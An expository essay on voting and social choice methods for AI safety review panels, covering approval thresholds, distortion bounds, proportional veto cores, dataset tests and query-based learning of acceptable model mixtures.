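B leads A by five approvals to three when the bar is 6, but A leads by three to two when the bar is raised to 7. A's approvals hardly depend on the bar because its scores are either very high or very low. B's scores are all 6 or 7, so it loses three approvals when the bar rises by one point.

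Whoever sets the bar can therefore decide the winner, even without meaning to. A panel sets its bar to separate candidates that are safe enough from the rest, and there is no reason the same bar should also identify the best candidate. If the panel adjusts the bar after seeing the scores, someone who wants A to win can easily make that happen.

### One set of rankings, many results

The winner can also change if reviewers choose their own bars for approval. In the example, suppose each reviewer approves either only her first choice or her first two. A always gets three approvals. B gets one from Reviewer 5 and one from each of Reviewers 1 to 4 who approves her second choice. There are 16 possible combinations of those four reviewers' decisions. A wins in five, B wins in five, and they tie in six.

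*The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems* (Saari and Van Newenhizen, 1988) gives an example with fifteen voters and three candidates, here called K, L and M. Six voters rank them K, M, L, five rank them L, M, K, and four rank them M, L, K. If all the voters approve only their first choice, K wins with six approvals. If at least two of the last four also approve L, and few others approve a second choice, L wins. If enough of the first eleven also approve M, M wins. M is the Condorcet winner, since nine voters prefer it to K and ten prefer it to L.

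Saari and Van Newenhizen proved that, with three or more candidates, some sets of rankings allow honest approval ballots to produce every possible order of the candidates, even when one candidate would win every majority comparison. They considered this a serious flaw because the result depends on how voters fill in their ballots and not only on how they rank the candidates. In the fifteen-voter example, the order K, M, L can't occur because K has exactly six approvals and L has at least five, so M's total can't fall between them. Doubling each group makes that order possible.

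Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, replied that this indeterminacy was a virtue. Voters can approve a second choice they like almost as much as their first and leave out one they like much less, so the result can reflect how strongly they feel. Saari and Newenhizen (1988), in *Is approval voting an 'unmitigated evil'?*, answered that Brams and his colleagues had not weighed this benefit against the drawback, and that results were indeterminate in quite a large range of cases.

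The example supports both sides. At a bar of 6, B wins although a majority prefers A. B also has the higher average score because Reviewers 4 and 5 scored A so low, and approvals reflect that difference in strength better than a majority comparison does. But with the milder scores of 5 and 4 used earlier for those two reviewers, A would have the higher average and B would still win. A safety panel can reduce the indeterminacy by defining "acceptable" in advance, so that reviewers don't choose their own bars, but the result can still depend on where the panel sets the common bar.

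Rankings have their own weaknesses. Saari and Van Newenhizen speak well of the *Borda count*, which with three candidates gives three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. It selects M in the fifteen-voter example, but in the five-reviewer example it gives A and B 11 points each. Reviewer 1 could break the tie in A's favour by ranking B below C, which would take a point from B. Brams and colleagues considered the Borda count highly vulnerable to such manipulation.

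A developer could also break the tie by submitting more variants. Suppose it adds a copy of B that every reviewer ranks just below B. With four points for a first place, B now has 16 points and A has 14, because the copy puts an extra candidate between B and A on the ballots of Reviewers 4 and 5. If C, which only one reviewer would approve, is removed instead, A beats B by three first places to two.

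Approvals avoid both problems as long as reviewers keep their standards fixed, because neither the copy nor C changes the approvals of A and B. Asking each reviewer to name only a favourite would be worse than either method, since similar candidates split the support. Brams and Fishburn recount that the conservative James Buckley won New York's 1970 US Senate election with 39% of the vote while two more liberal candidates divided the other 61%.

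### How bad the choice can be

Computer scientists compare voting rules by their worst possible result. They assume each voter places a numerical value on each candidate, and call the sum of a candidate's values its *welfare*. A rule's *distortion* is the largest possible ratio of the best candidate's welfare to the welfare of the candidate the rule selects. A rule with a distortion of 1 always selects the best candidate.

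In the example, the scores add up to 32 for B and 29 for A, so selecting A gives a ratio of 32/29, or 1.10. With the milder scores, A's total is 35, and selecting B gives a ratio of 35/32, or 1.09. The votes and rankings are the same in both cases, so a deterministic rule that uses only these must choose wrongly in one of them.

Ebadian, Latifian and Shah, in *The Distortion of Approval Voting with Runoff*, assume that each voter's values add up to 1 and that all voters use the same bar. With m candidates, they find that the best bar for approval voting is 1/m. At least one candidate must be worth 1/m or more to each voter, so everyone approves something. If there are n voters, the winner therefore has some number k of approvals that is at least n/m. Its welfare is at least k/m. Any other candidate has at most k approvals, each worth at most 1, and is worth less than 1/m to everyone else.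 Its welfare is therefore at most k + (n − k)/m. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

distortion ≤ m + n/k − 1 ≤ 2m − 1.

With three candidates, the best one can have at most five times the winner's welfare. If the bar is much higher, there may be no approvals at all, and the distortion then has no limit. Ebadian and colleagues also point out that there is no useful limit if voters have different bars.

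The next table shows how the lowest achievable distortion grows with m, ignoring constant factors. In a runoff, the voters compare two finalists. A majority runoff selects the one more voters prefer, and a proportional runoff selects each finalist with probability equal to its share of the vote.

| Voters provide | Rule without chance | Rule that may use chance |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals with the best common bar | m | √m |
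| Rankings | m² | √m |
| Approvals, then a majority runoff | m² | m |
| Approvals, then a proportional runoff | m | between m^0.6 and m |

If the voting rule uses no randomness, approvals with a well-chosen common bar therefore have a much better guarantee than rankings. A ranking shows which candidate a voter puts first, but not whether she values it at 1 or only slightly more than the others. The simplest rule that reaches √m for approvals selects the most approved candidate half the time and a random candidate otherwise. A safety panel could consider this rule only if every candidate in the draw had already passed.

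These limits apply only loosely to a safety panel. They assume that each reviewer's values add up to 1, so a reviewer who finds all the candidates dangerous contributes as much total value as one who finds them all safe. They also describe only the worst case, which is weak evidence of how often a rule will go wrong.

### Random bars

Drawing the approval thresholds at random can give approvals an even better guarantee. Benadè and colleagues studied participatory budgeting, in which residents choose public projects that fit a fixed budget. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) reports their proof that distortion grows no faster than log² m if residents approve every project worth at least a given threshold. With rankings, it grows at least as fast as √m. According to a survey, *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023),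 the result for approvals requires a separate random threshold for each resident and a rule that may use chance. If everyone has the same arbitrary threshold and the rule doesn't use chance, the distortion has no limit.

Random bars help because, on average, approvals then rank the candidates in the same order as their total scores, although no reviewer reports a score. In the example, suppose A, B and C have all passed some earlier test, and each reviewer draws a bar at random from the whole numbers 1 to 10. A reviewer who scores a candidate 7 approves it at seven of the ten possible bars. Each candidate's expected number of approvals is therefore one tenth of its total score, which gives B 3.2 expected approvals, A 2.9 and C 2.4.

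With only five reviewers, luck still matters a lot. B would get more approvals than A 44% of the time, the same number 36% of the time and fewer 20% of the time. The mathematical advantage of approvals over rankings is also certain only for very long lists of candidates. With m = 100 candidates and all constant factors set to 1, log² m is about 21, while √m is only 10. A panel with three candidates would usually do better to ask reviewers for their scores.

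### How many reviewers should approve the best candidate

*Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules* (Pierczyński and Skowron, 2019) measures the loss by distance. Voters and candidates are represented as points, and each voter prefers the candidates closest to her. In a safety panel, the positions could represent how much importance reviewers give to different dangers. The best candidate has the smallest total distance to all the voters. Each voter approves every candidate within a certain distance of her, and this distance is the same for all voters.

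The worst-case ratio between the winner's total distance and the best candidate's then depends on how many voters approve the best candidate.

| Share of voters who approve the best candidate | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% to 50% | 3 |
| 71% (five of seven) | 4.5 |
| 90% | 11 |
| 100% | No limit |

No ranking rule that avoids randomness can guarantee a ratio below 3, and several well-known ones guarantee only a ratio of 5. Approvals can therefore match the best of these rules, but only if neither too many nor too few voters approve the best candidate. If everyone approves it, everyone may also approve a much worse candidate.

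These results create a conflict for a safety panel that uses a strict quota. The quota passes only candidates that most reviewers approve, but approval counts are most useful for choosing among candidates when no more than half of the reviewers approve the best one. The panel can resolve this by asking reviewers a second question with a higher bar, such as "Is this candidate clearly safer than the standard requires?"

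The second bar could also depend on each reviewer's favourite. In *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* (2023), each voter approves the candidates whose distance from her is within a fixed multiple of her distance to her favourite. If all the points lie on a line, the worst-case ratio falls to about 1.83. Such an approval means that a candidate is nearly as good as the voter's favourite, so it can't show whether the candidate is safe enough.

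Pierczyński and Skowron also considered a panel that wants to choose the candidate that the most voters accept. Approval voting selects that candidate by definition. Rankings don't show which candidates voters accept, so any ranking rule can select one whose acceptance rate is 50 percentage points below the highest, even when there is a Condorcet winner. In the example, A is the Condorcet winner and three of the five reviewers accept it, while all five accept B, so the gap is 40 points.

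### Approvals as evidence about the best candidate

If one candidate is in fact the safest, approvals are evidence about which one it is. Procaccia and Shah asked in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?* when the most approved candidate is also the most likely to be the best. In their model, the candidates have a true order, and each voter independently sees a distorted version of it, with larger distortions less likely. Each voter approves the top k candidates in the order she sees.

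Whether the most approved candidate is the most likely to be the best depends on how the model measures distortion. If the model counts the pairs of candidates that a voter sees in the wrong order, the most approved candidate is always the most likely to be the best. Procaccia and Shah found exceptions with four other measures. In one example, two voters each approve b and c, and three others approve a and d, a and b, and a and c respectively. Candidates a, b and c have three approvals each, but under three of these measures b and c are more likely than a to be the best. Approval counts do not record which other candidates each voter approved.

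The exceptions don't matter much in practice. If every reviewer approves only one candidate, or all but one, counting approvals is optimal under very mild assumptions. This covers any choice among three candidates in which all reviewers approve the same number. In experiments with real data, counting approvals was usually about as accurate as the optimal method. But reviewers who apply a safety bar will often approve different numbers of candidates, and the model assumes they all approve the same number.

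Allouche and colleagues studied ballots of different lengths, where one answer is correct and voters approve every answer they think could be right. If the task is to identify the language in a recording, someone who approves only "Arabic" and "Hebrew" probably knows more about the language than someone who also approves "Persian" and "Turkish". A longer list is also more likely to include the right answer by luck. With four possible answers, a random list of three includes the right one 75% of the time, and a random list of one includes it 25% of the time.

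They proved that shorter lists should have more weight whenever being on a longer list is weaker evidence that an answer is right. In one such model, each approval has a weight of 1 divided by the length of the list. In another model, all approvals have equal weight, so plain counting is optimal. On three image-labelling datasets, rules that gave shorter lists more weight did better than plain counting.

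In the example, Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 approve A and B, Reviewer 4 approves B and C, and Reviewer 5 approves only B. If each reviewer has one point, split equally among the candidates they approve, B gets 3 points, A gets 1.5 and C gets 0.5, so B still wins.

This weighting makes sense if the panel asks "Which candidates might be the safest?" but usually not if it asks "Which are acceptable?" A reviewer may approve few candidates because she has a high bar or because most of them are bad, and neither means she is better informed. The weighting would also give her another reason to reject acceptable candidates. For example, Reviewer 1 would double the weight of her approval of A by withholding her approval of B.

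### Choosing a small set of AI systems

Sometimes a developer or customer wants several systems that work well together. *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback* (Neoh, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats each task as a voter and judges a set of systems by its best answer to each task. With binary feedback, a task "approves" the systems that solve it, and the aim is to maximize the number of tasks that at least one chosen system solves.

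The systems with the most approvals may make a poor set because they can solve mostly the same tasks. Suppose the first solves 80 of 100 tasks, the second solves 78 of the same 80, and the third solves 50, including the 20 that the first can't solve. The first two together solve 80 tasks, while the first and third solve all 100. A better method starts with the system that solves the most tasks and repeatedly adds the one that solves the most tasks the set still fails. The resulting set is guaranteed to solve at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as many tasks as the best set of the same size, apart from a small sampling error. Neoh and colleagues reduce the number of evaluations by testing further systems mainly on tasks that the current set fails.

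With pairwise feedback, an evaluator says only which of two answers is better. Majority preferences can form cycles, so there may be no set of systems that beats every other set of the same size. Neoh and colleagues instead look for a set that beats each system outside it on as many tasks as possible. Adding one system at a time has no direct guarantee for this goal, so they apply that method to a related measure and convert the result. In their small experiments, systems chosen to complement one another could do much better than the individually strongest ones.

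Judging a set by its best answer suits mathematics problems, where somebody can check the answers. It is less suitable for safety, because if users can reach any system in the set, they can reach the least safe one.

### Screening first and ranking afterwards

A panel can decide in two stages so that one vote doesn't serve two purposes. It first votes on whether each candidate is acceptable, then ranks only those that reach the quota. Some elections use a similar procedure, in which voters approve any number of candidates and the top two go to a runoff. St. Louis elected its mayor this way in 2021, with four candidates in the first round.

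The theoretical results seem to count against a second stage, since a majority runoff worsens the distortion of approval voting from m to m². Ebadian and colleagues explain the problem with an example like this one. Of 100 voters choosing among five candidates, 49 value the first at 1 and the others at 0, while 51 value the first at 0 and each of the others at ¼. The first candidate has a total welfare of 49 and each of the others 12.75, but the first loses every majority runoff by 51 to 49, even if the people who choose the finalists know everyone's exact values.

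Average results look better. In simulations by Ebadian and colleagues with 200 voters and up to 100 candidates, adding a majority runoff usually increased the winner's welfare. They also used 134 sets of real rankings, but in both cases they drew the voters' values at random, so the simulations don't show how strongly safety reviewers would feel about the candidates.

A strict first stage also limits how bad the second stage's choice can be. If at least five of seven reviewers must give a candidate 6 or more out of 10, every candidate that passes has a total score of at least 30 out of 70. The best of them can score at most 2.3 times as much as the one the panel selects. If all seven reviewers must give 6 or more, every candidate that passes scores at least 42 and the ratio is at most 1.7. The second stage cannot recover a good candidate that the first stage wrongly rejected.

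The quota can also decide the winner. With a quota of three in the example, A and B both pass, and A wins the second-stage majority vote by three to two, although one reviewer scored it 1 and another scored it 2. With a quota of four, only B passes. If the panel keeps the quota of three but compares average scores in the second stage, B wins. A majority vote makes sense if the reviewers disagree mostly about which of two safe candidates is slightly better. It is harder to defend when a minority considers one of them dangerous, whether or not that objection should block the candidate outright.

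Voting in two stages gives reviewers less reason to reject acceptable candidates. Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 prefer A, and with a quota of three they can approve B in the first stage and still get A chosen in the second. Under approval voting, they had to withhold their approval of B to get the same result. But a reviewer whose favourite would lose to a rival in the second stage may still reject that rival to keep it out.

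The panel can collect approvals and rankings on one ballot. Each reviewer ranks all the candidates and draws a line below the last acceptable one. The chair counts the approvals, removes the candidates below the quota, and uses the rankings only to choose among those that remain. Unlike a city electing a mayor, the panel doesn't have to produce a winner. If only one candidate passes, the rankings aren't needed, and if none does, the panel should not send the two least bad ones to a runoff.

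## When a minority's objection should block a candidate

In the example, A passes under a quota of three, even though Reviewers 4 and 5 both reject it and rank it last. It would also pass if the two rejections came from reviewers with minor, unrelated doubts who each ranked it second. A panel that collects rankings as well as votes can distinguish these cases. Dong and colleagues use both to determine when a minority should be able to block an option that a majority accepts.

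They study what they call *collective consent*, in which a group decides which options on a list to permit and someone else later chooses one of them. Because any permitted option could be chosen, each has to be defensible on its own. They also want every exclusion to be traceable to particular voters or to a better option.

The work belongs to a project on combining people's safety preferences for AI systems, led by Markus Brill, one of the paper's authors. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the project as one of six teams on the social side of *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme. ARIA hopes to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses scientific models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. A proof that an agent stays within certain limits is useful only if the limits are sensible, and people disagree about what the limits should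 be. Heitzig (2024), in *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, pointed out that the programme's founding document explicitly mentioned social choice theory.

### Three grounds for exclusion

A quota excludes only candidates with too little support. Dong and colleagues would also exclude a candidate that harms a minority disproportionately or is decisively worse than another. To protect minorities, they adapt the *proportional veto*, which the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. It lets a group rule out a share of the options equal to its share of the voters, so a fifth of the voters can rule out roughly the fifth of the options they like least. Moulin proved that giving groups more power than this would sometimes rule out every option.

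### The Disapproval Veto Core

Moulin's rule uses only rankings. Dong and colleagues add votes, so that nobody can help to block a candidate she approves. Let n be the number of reviewers, |S| the number in a group S, and the *menu* the full list of candidates. S blocks candidate x if

1. every member of S rejects x, and
2. the candidates that every member of S prefers to x make up more than 1 − |S|/n of the menu.

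The *Disapproval Veto Core* consists of the candidates that no group blocks. To block a candidate on a panel of five, a single reviewer must prefer more than 80% of the menu to it, a pair must agree on more than 60%, and a group of three on more than 40%.

In the example, Reviewers 4 and 5 both reject A and prefer B and C to it. B and C make up 67% of the menu, so the two reviewers together block A, though neither could alone. Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 block C because they all reject it and prefer A and B to it. Nobody rejects B, so B is the only candidate left.

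Dong and colleagues also describe the rule as a game in which reviewers use equal budgets to remove candidates. The budgets together are just enough to remove every candidate, so with five reviewers and three candidates, each reviewer's budget covers three-fifths of a candidate. To block x, a group needs a combined budget that is more than enough to remove x and every other candidate that at least one member ranks no higher than x. Reviewers 4 and 5 can block A because they both rank it at the bottom, which means they need to remove only A, and their combined budget covers 1.2 candidates.

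The core treats a candidate's low position on the menu as a strong objection, without measuring how strongly anyone objects. Reviewers 4 and 5 would still block A if they gave it the milder scores of 5 and 4. Relying on position can be misleading if all the candidates are nearly equally good.

Dong and colleagues prove that any rule must block at least as much as this core if it names the groups responsible for each exclusion and meets four conditions:

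- If the panel splits into two camps with opposite rankings, and one camp rejects everything, that camp can block its proportional share of the menu.
- Whether a group blocks a candidate doesn't depend on anyone outside the group.
- A group keeps its block if a member comes to prefer more candidates to the blocked one.
- A group keeps its block if a member approves more of the other candidates.

The core is therefore a minimum for anyone who accepts these conditions, but it has serious defects as a safety rule. It always passes at least one candidate, even if every reviewer rejects everything. It can also pass only a candidate that nobody approves, while blocking others that most reviewers approve. Suppose five reviewers judge six candidates. Each of the first five candidates is approved by four reviewers and rejected and ranked last by the fifth, who is a different reviewer each time. All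 five reviewers reject the sixth candidate and rank it second to last. Each reviewer prefers five-sixths of the candidates to her last choice, which exceeds the 80% threshold for blocking it alone, so the first five candidates are all blocked. No group agrees on enough better candidates to block the sixth, so it passes.

An extra rejection can also help a candidate. Suppose a sixth reviewer joins the panel in the main example, approves only B and ranks A above C. A now has three rejections instead of two, but it passes. Reviewers 4 and 5 are now only a third of the panel, so to block A they must prefer more than two-thirds of the menu to it, and they prefer exactly two-thirds. The new reviewer can't help them block A because she doesn't share their preference for C over A.

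### Weighting the veto by approvals

Dong and colleagues fix both defects with the *Approval-Weighted Veto Core*, which compares a group with the candidate's supporters instead of the whole panel. If a reviewers approve x, a group S that rejects x blocks it when

|S|/a > 1 − (share of the menu that every member of S prefers to x).

A candidate with no approvals fails automatically. If more reviewers reject x than approve it, and S is the group of everyone who rejects it, then |S|/a is above 1. The right-hand side can't exceed 1, so the group blocks x however its members rank it. Every candidate that passes therefore has approval from at least half the panel. An extra rejection can never help a candidate, because it doesn't change the number of approvals.

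In the example, A has three approvals, so Reviewers 4 and 5 have a ratio of 2/3. The share of the menu that they don't both prefer to A is 1/3, so they block A again. Reviewer 1 can block C alone, since C has one approval and she prefers A and B. Only B is left, as before. In the case with six candidates and five reviewers, the weighted core passes nothing. Dong and colleagues accept that outcome, but add that a panel content with less protection for minorities could reasonably pass the five candidates with four approvals each.

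A group's power is the share of the menu it can keep out whatever everyone else does. The hardest case for a group of s reviewers out of n is when all the others approve the candidate. There are then n − s approvals, so the group's power is s/(n − s), compared with s/n in the plain core. Doubling every budget in the plain core would also guarantee majority support, but it would double the power of even the smallest groups.

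### A decisively better alternative

Dong and colleagues compare candidates in pairs to find out whether a candidate has a decisively better alternative. In a comparison of x with y, x's count is the number of reviewers who approve x and reject y, plus those who reject both but prefer x. Reviewers who approve both are not included. Candidate x beats or ties y if its count is at least as high as y's. These comparisons can form cycles, so the *disapproval Smith set* keeps every candidate that can reach each of the others through a chain of wins or ties.

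In the example, B beats A by two to zero and C by four to zero, so the set contains only B. Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 prefer A to B, but this has no effect because they approve both. Whenever some candidates have unanimous approval, the set contains exactly those candidates.

A panel can apply the weighted core first and then take the disapproval Smith set of the remaining candidates. The table gives the guarantees for a panel of seven. A united group can block any share of the menu that is less than the share shown in the middle columns.

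| Rule | Minimum approval | Two of seven can block | Three of seven can block | Excludes others if some candidates are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority quota | Half | 0% | 0% | No |
| Plain veto core | None | 29% | 43% | No |
| Plain core with doubled budgets | Half | 57% | 86% | No |
| Weighted veto core | Half | 40% | 75% | No |
| Disapproval Smith set | None | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Weighted core, then Smith set | Half | 40% | 75% | Yes |

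The last column describes a very strong veto. Once one candidate has unanimous approval, a single rejection is enough to exclude any other candidate. This is sensible if the developer needs only one system, but it may block a safe candidate that serves a different purpose. A panel that only decides which candidates are acceptable could omit this step.

### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on two sources of real votes and rankings, two sets of cases built from surveys, and a set of simulated elections. The most relevant is *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI researchers collected to find out what people value in chatbot answers. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries ranked four possible answers to prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and could flag answers as unacceptable.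 Dong and colleagues counted every unflagged answer as approved and dropped prompts where nobody flagged an answer, which left 319 cases.

The political data come from nine surveys and experiments around real elections. The kidney cases use 301 people's views on who should receive a transplant, applied to 100 simulated patients at a time. The Moral Machine cases treat 137 countries as voters. Each country's preferences are based on its residents' answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars, and are applied to 100 random policies.

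| Dataset | Cases | Majority quota passed a candidate that a minority could block | Plain veto core passed a candidate that most voters rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Simulated elections | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The weighted core had no failures of either kind, as guaranteed, and it passed roughly as many candidates as the majority quota did. The plain core was often extremely permissive. In the typical political election, the least popular candidate it passed had 4% approval. In 12 CoVal cases and 27 kidney cases, a rule that compared the average score with the average bar passed candidates that a minority could block, because enthusiastic supporters can outweigh a united minority in an average.

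In 175 CoVal cases, at least one answer had unanimous approval. In 132 of those, the weighted core also passed an answer that somebody had rejected. Adding the disapproval Smith set prevented this but made the panel much more selective. In the kidney cases, the panel then usually passed only about one candidate in a hundred.

These numbers show that the rules often give different results, but not that the veto rules lead to better decisions. Dong and colleagues count a failure whenever a rule breaks one of their own principles. No dataset records whether a blocked candidate would have done harm, and none of the voters were safety reviewers. The CoVal approvals are doubtful, since a participant who skipped the optional flag may not have considered the answer acceptable. For the kidney and Moral Machine cases, the researchers calculated the votes from a model of people's preferences.

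### Padding the menu

Both veto cores need rankings as well as votes, but the combined ballot from the previous section provides both. The verdict on one candidate also depends on which others are being considered, which is a harder problem.

Suppose the developer adds a candidate D that all five reviewers reject and rank last. Nobody has changed their mind about A. Reviewers 4 and 5 still prefer B and C to A, but B and C are now only 50% of the four-candidate menu, and the two reviewers need more than 60% to block A, so A passes the plain core. Their combined budget is now enough to remove 1.6 candidates, but they would have to remove both D and A.

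Under the weighted core, A stays blocked for longer. Reviewers 4 and 5 have a ratio of 2/3, so they block A as long as more than 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 of the options on the menu are ones they both prefer to A.

| Candidates added below A | Share of the menu both prefer to A | Plain core: needs more than 60% | Weighted core: needs more than 33.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | Blocks A | Blocks A |
| 1 | 50.0% | Passes A | Blocks A |
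| 2 | 40.0% | Passes A | Blocks A |
| 3 | 33.3% | Passes A | Passes A |

With two additions, the plain core also passes C, even though four of the five reviewers reject C. The disapproval Smith set still excludes A in every row, because B has unanimous approval. But if the developer leaves out B and submits A, C and D, A passes even when the weighted core is followed by the Smith set.

Removing candidates that nobody approves would stop this trick, but the developer could use slightly worse copies of A instead. If everyone ranks the copies just below A, Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 may well approve them. One copy is enough to get A through the plain core, and three are enough for the weighted core. Applying a quota of three first doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes C. Reviewers 4 and 5 then prefer only half of the remaining menu to A, so the plain core passes A.

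Adding good candidates, by contrast, makes it easier for a minority to block one. If the developer adds a copy of B that everyone approves and ranks just below B, Reviewer 4 prefers three-quarters of the menu to A, so under the weighted core she can block A without Reviewer 5. More generally, once there are more candidates than reviewers, such as eight variants and a panel of seven, the plain core lets any reviewer block the candidate she ranks last, provided she also rejects it.

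At the opposite extreme, the panel judges only one candidate. Reviewers have no alternative to prefer, so the plain core passes the candidate even if everyone rejects it. The weighted core becomes a simple majority rule that also passes ties. Many safety panels will see one candidate at a time, and in those cases a veto core gives a minority no protection.

Dong and colleagues varied the size of the menu in their simulations from five candidates to 50. The plain core consistently passed 55% to 60% of the candidates and the weighted core 27% to 30%. But the extra candidates were ordinary ones, so the simulations don't test deliberate padding. Dong and colleagues cite work by Kondratev and Ianovski on versions of Moulin's core that examines, among other properties, whether last-ranked candidates affect the result. Until someone adapts a rule of that kind to use both votes and rankings, a panel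 should choose the menu itself and treat variants of one model as a single entry.

### Honest rankings

Dong and colleagues assume that voters tell the truth and leave open how far their rules encourage honesty. In the example, Reviewer 5 can gain by lying. Suppose she rejects both A and C but honestly ranks A above C. She and Reviewer 4 agree only that B is better than A. That is a third of the menu, too little to block A under either core, so A passes. If she moves A to the bottom of her ranking, the two of them block it. The lie has no downside for her, because the other reviewers block C anyway.

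Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 have no equivalent way to rescue A, because they already approve it and how they rank it doesn't matter. They could block B under either core by rejecting it and ranking it last. With the weighted core, the panel would then pass nothing, so the majority could threaten to do this unless Reviewers 4 and 5 dropped their objection.

### Conflicts of value and disagreements about facts

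A proportional veto makes the most sense when people want different things and a decision could harm some of them to benefit the rest. Bachmann and colleagues address this kind of conflict by treating the legitimate interests of people affected by an AI system as preferences to combine. If an assistant's answers suit most users but demean a religious minority, the minority's objection isn't necessarily a mistake that the majority should correct.

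CoVal contains real examples of such conflicts. Its participants ranked answers and also wrote and rated criteria for a good answer. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid religious commentary unless asked, and another was that it should include the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues published the full set of criteria, about 15 per prompt, and a shorter set of at most four per prompt that were highly rated and compatible with each other. They warn that the shorter set often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

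They then compared both sets with new rankings of answers to 140 prompts. The full criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on 75% of answer pairs and the shorter criteria on 76%. A developer that checked only agreement with the crowd would therefore see no drawback to dropping the less popular criteria. Both sets predicted individual participants' choices only a little more than 60% of the time. In its earlier work on public input, OpenAI also focused on preferences shared across the crowd when it revised the document that sets out how its models should behave.

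Safety ratings also differ between groups. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant analysed safety labels from demographically diverse people in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*. The labels contradicted one another, and existing ways of combining them didn't remove the contradictions but did erase differences between intersectional groups (those defined by several characteristics at once, such as age and ethnicity). Measures from social choice theory helped to show which minorities the combined labels disadvantaged. This supports protecting minorities when a panel judges offensive or demeaning output, but it doesn't show that a proportional veto is the best way to do so.

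The argument is much weaker when reviewers disagree about a fact, such as whether a model can escape its test environment. Two reviewers who reject the same candidate may have found the same flaw, or they may have misread the same report. Their agreement doesn't entitle them to a share of the decision. If both are wrong, a veto blocks a safe candidate. The panel can already account for the harm of wrong approvals when it sets its quota.

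A proportional veto can also be too weak when an objection is factual. If Reviewer 5 approved A, Reviewer 4 couldn't block it alone under either core, even with conclusive proof of a dangerous flaw.

Reviewers also rarely represent the people who would be harmed. Reviewers 4 and 5 might be security experts with no personal stake in A, while the three who approve it might know more about the users at risk. A veto based on group size protects an affected minority only if its members, or people who speak for them, are on the panel. A company that chooses reviewers for technical skill can't assume this.

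A panel could let a blocking minority pause a release instead of ending it, and require the minority to say whether it objects to the evidence or to who would bear the harm. An objection to the evidence would lead to further tests and a second vote. The case for letting the block stand is stronger if the minority is being asked to accept a harm.

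## Learning more from further accept-or-reject questions

When a panel blocks a candidate, the developer can change the proposal and ask again. A single vote shows only whether a reviewer thinks a candidate clears her bar, but a series of votes on proposals that differ in small steps can show where the bar is. Training dozens of slightly different models for this would be expensive. It is much cheaper to vary a *mixture*, a deployment that sends each request to one of several candidates at random, with fixed probabilities. Developers already route users this way when they compare versions in A/B tests.

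### Two chatbots and three limits

An example from Teh and Goldberg's *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) has two versions of a chatbot. The cautious version gives a harmful reply to 0.1% of risky prompts and refuses 15% of harmless requests. The permissive version has rates of 0.9% and 3%. A safety team allows at most 0.5% harmful replies and a customer allows at most 10% refusals, so each version alone breaks one limit. If 55% of conversations go to the cautious version and 45% to the permissive one, the rates are

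harmful replies = 0.55 × 0.1% + 0.45 × 0.9% = 0.46%

refusals = 0.55 × 15% + 0.45 × 3% = 9.6%,

which meet both limits. Any cautious share from 50% to 58.3% would do so.

Now suppose a regulator caps harmful replies at 0.3%. At least 75% of conversations must then go to the cautious version, but the customer's limit allows at most 58.3%, so no mixture satisfies everyone.

| Share sent to the cautious version | Harmful replies | Refusals | Who objects |
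|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90% | 3.0% | Safety team, regulator |
| 55% | 0.46% | 9.6% | Regulator |
| 66.7% | 0.37% | 11.0% | Regulator, customer |
| 75% | 0.30% | 12.0% | Customer |
| 100% | 0.10% | 15.0% | Customer |

### Locating one reviewer's boundary

Suppose the customer won't reveal her limit but will say whether a proposed mixture is acceptable. She approves the permissive version alone and rejects the cautious one. The developer then proposes mixtures, and she approves a cautious share of 50%, rejects 75% and 62.5%, and approves 56.25%. After these four questions, the developer knows her answer changes between 56.25% and 62.5%. Each further question halves the range, so ten questions in all would narrow it to about a tenth of a percentage point. A developer that knows both versions' refusal rates can then work out her limit of 10%.

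Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, extended this search to any number of candidates and reviewers. As in the first section's model, each reviewer has a score for every candidate and a bar. Her score for a mixture is the average of the candidates' scores, weighted by their shares. If x₁ to xₘ are the shares of m candidates, reviewer i approves the mixture when

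x₁sᵢ(1) + x₂sᵢ(2) + … + xₘsᵢ(m) ≥ bᵢ.

With three candidates, every mixture is a point in a triangle whose corners are the candidates. The mixtures that score exactly at the reviewer's bar lie on a straight line, and she approves everything on one side of it. With more candidates, the line becomes a flat boundary in more dimensions, and each side of it is a half-space. So if she approves two mixtures, she must also approve every blend of them.

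The developer can find her boundary in three steps:

1. Ask about each candidate alone. If she approves them all, she approves every mixture, and if she rejects them all, she rejects every mixture.
2. Otherwise, take one rejected candidate and mix it with each approved candidate in turn. As the approved candidate's share rises, her answer changes exactly once, and repeated halving finds the turning point.
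3. Take an approved candidate that she scores above her bar, and search in the same way between it and each of the other rejected candidates.

This gives m − 1 turning points, which are enough to fix the boundary. If every candidate she approves is exactly at her bar, the third step is unnecessary, because she approves only mixtures made entirely of approved candidates. In the example with five reviewers, Reviewer 4 scores A at 1, B at 6 and C at 7, with a bar of 6. Between A and C, her answer changes when C's share reaches five-sixths. Between A and B, it changes only when the mixture is entirely B. Her boundary is the line through those two points.

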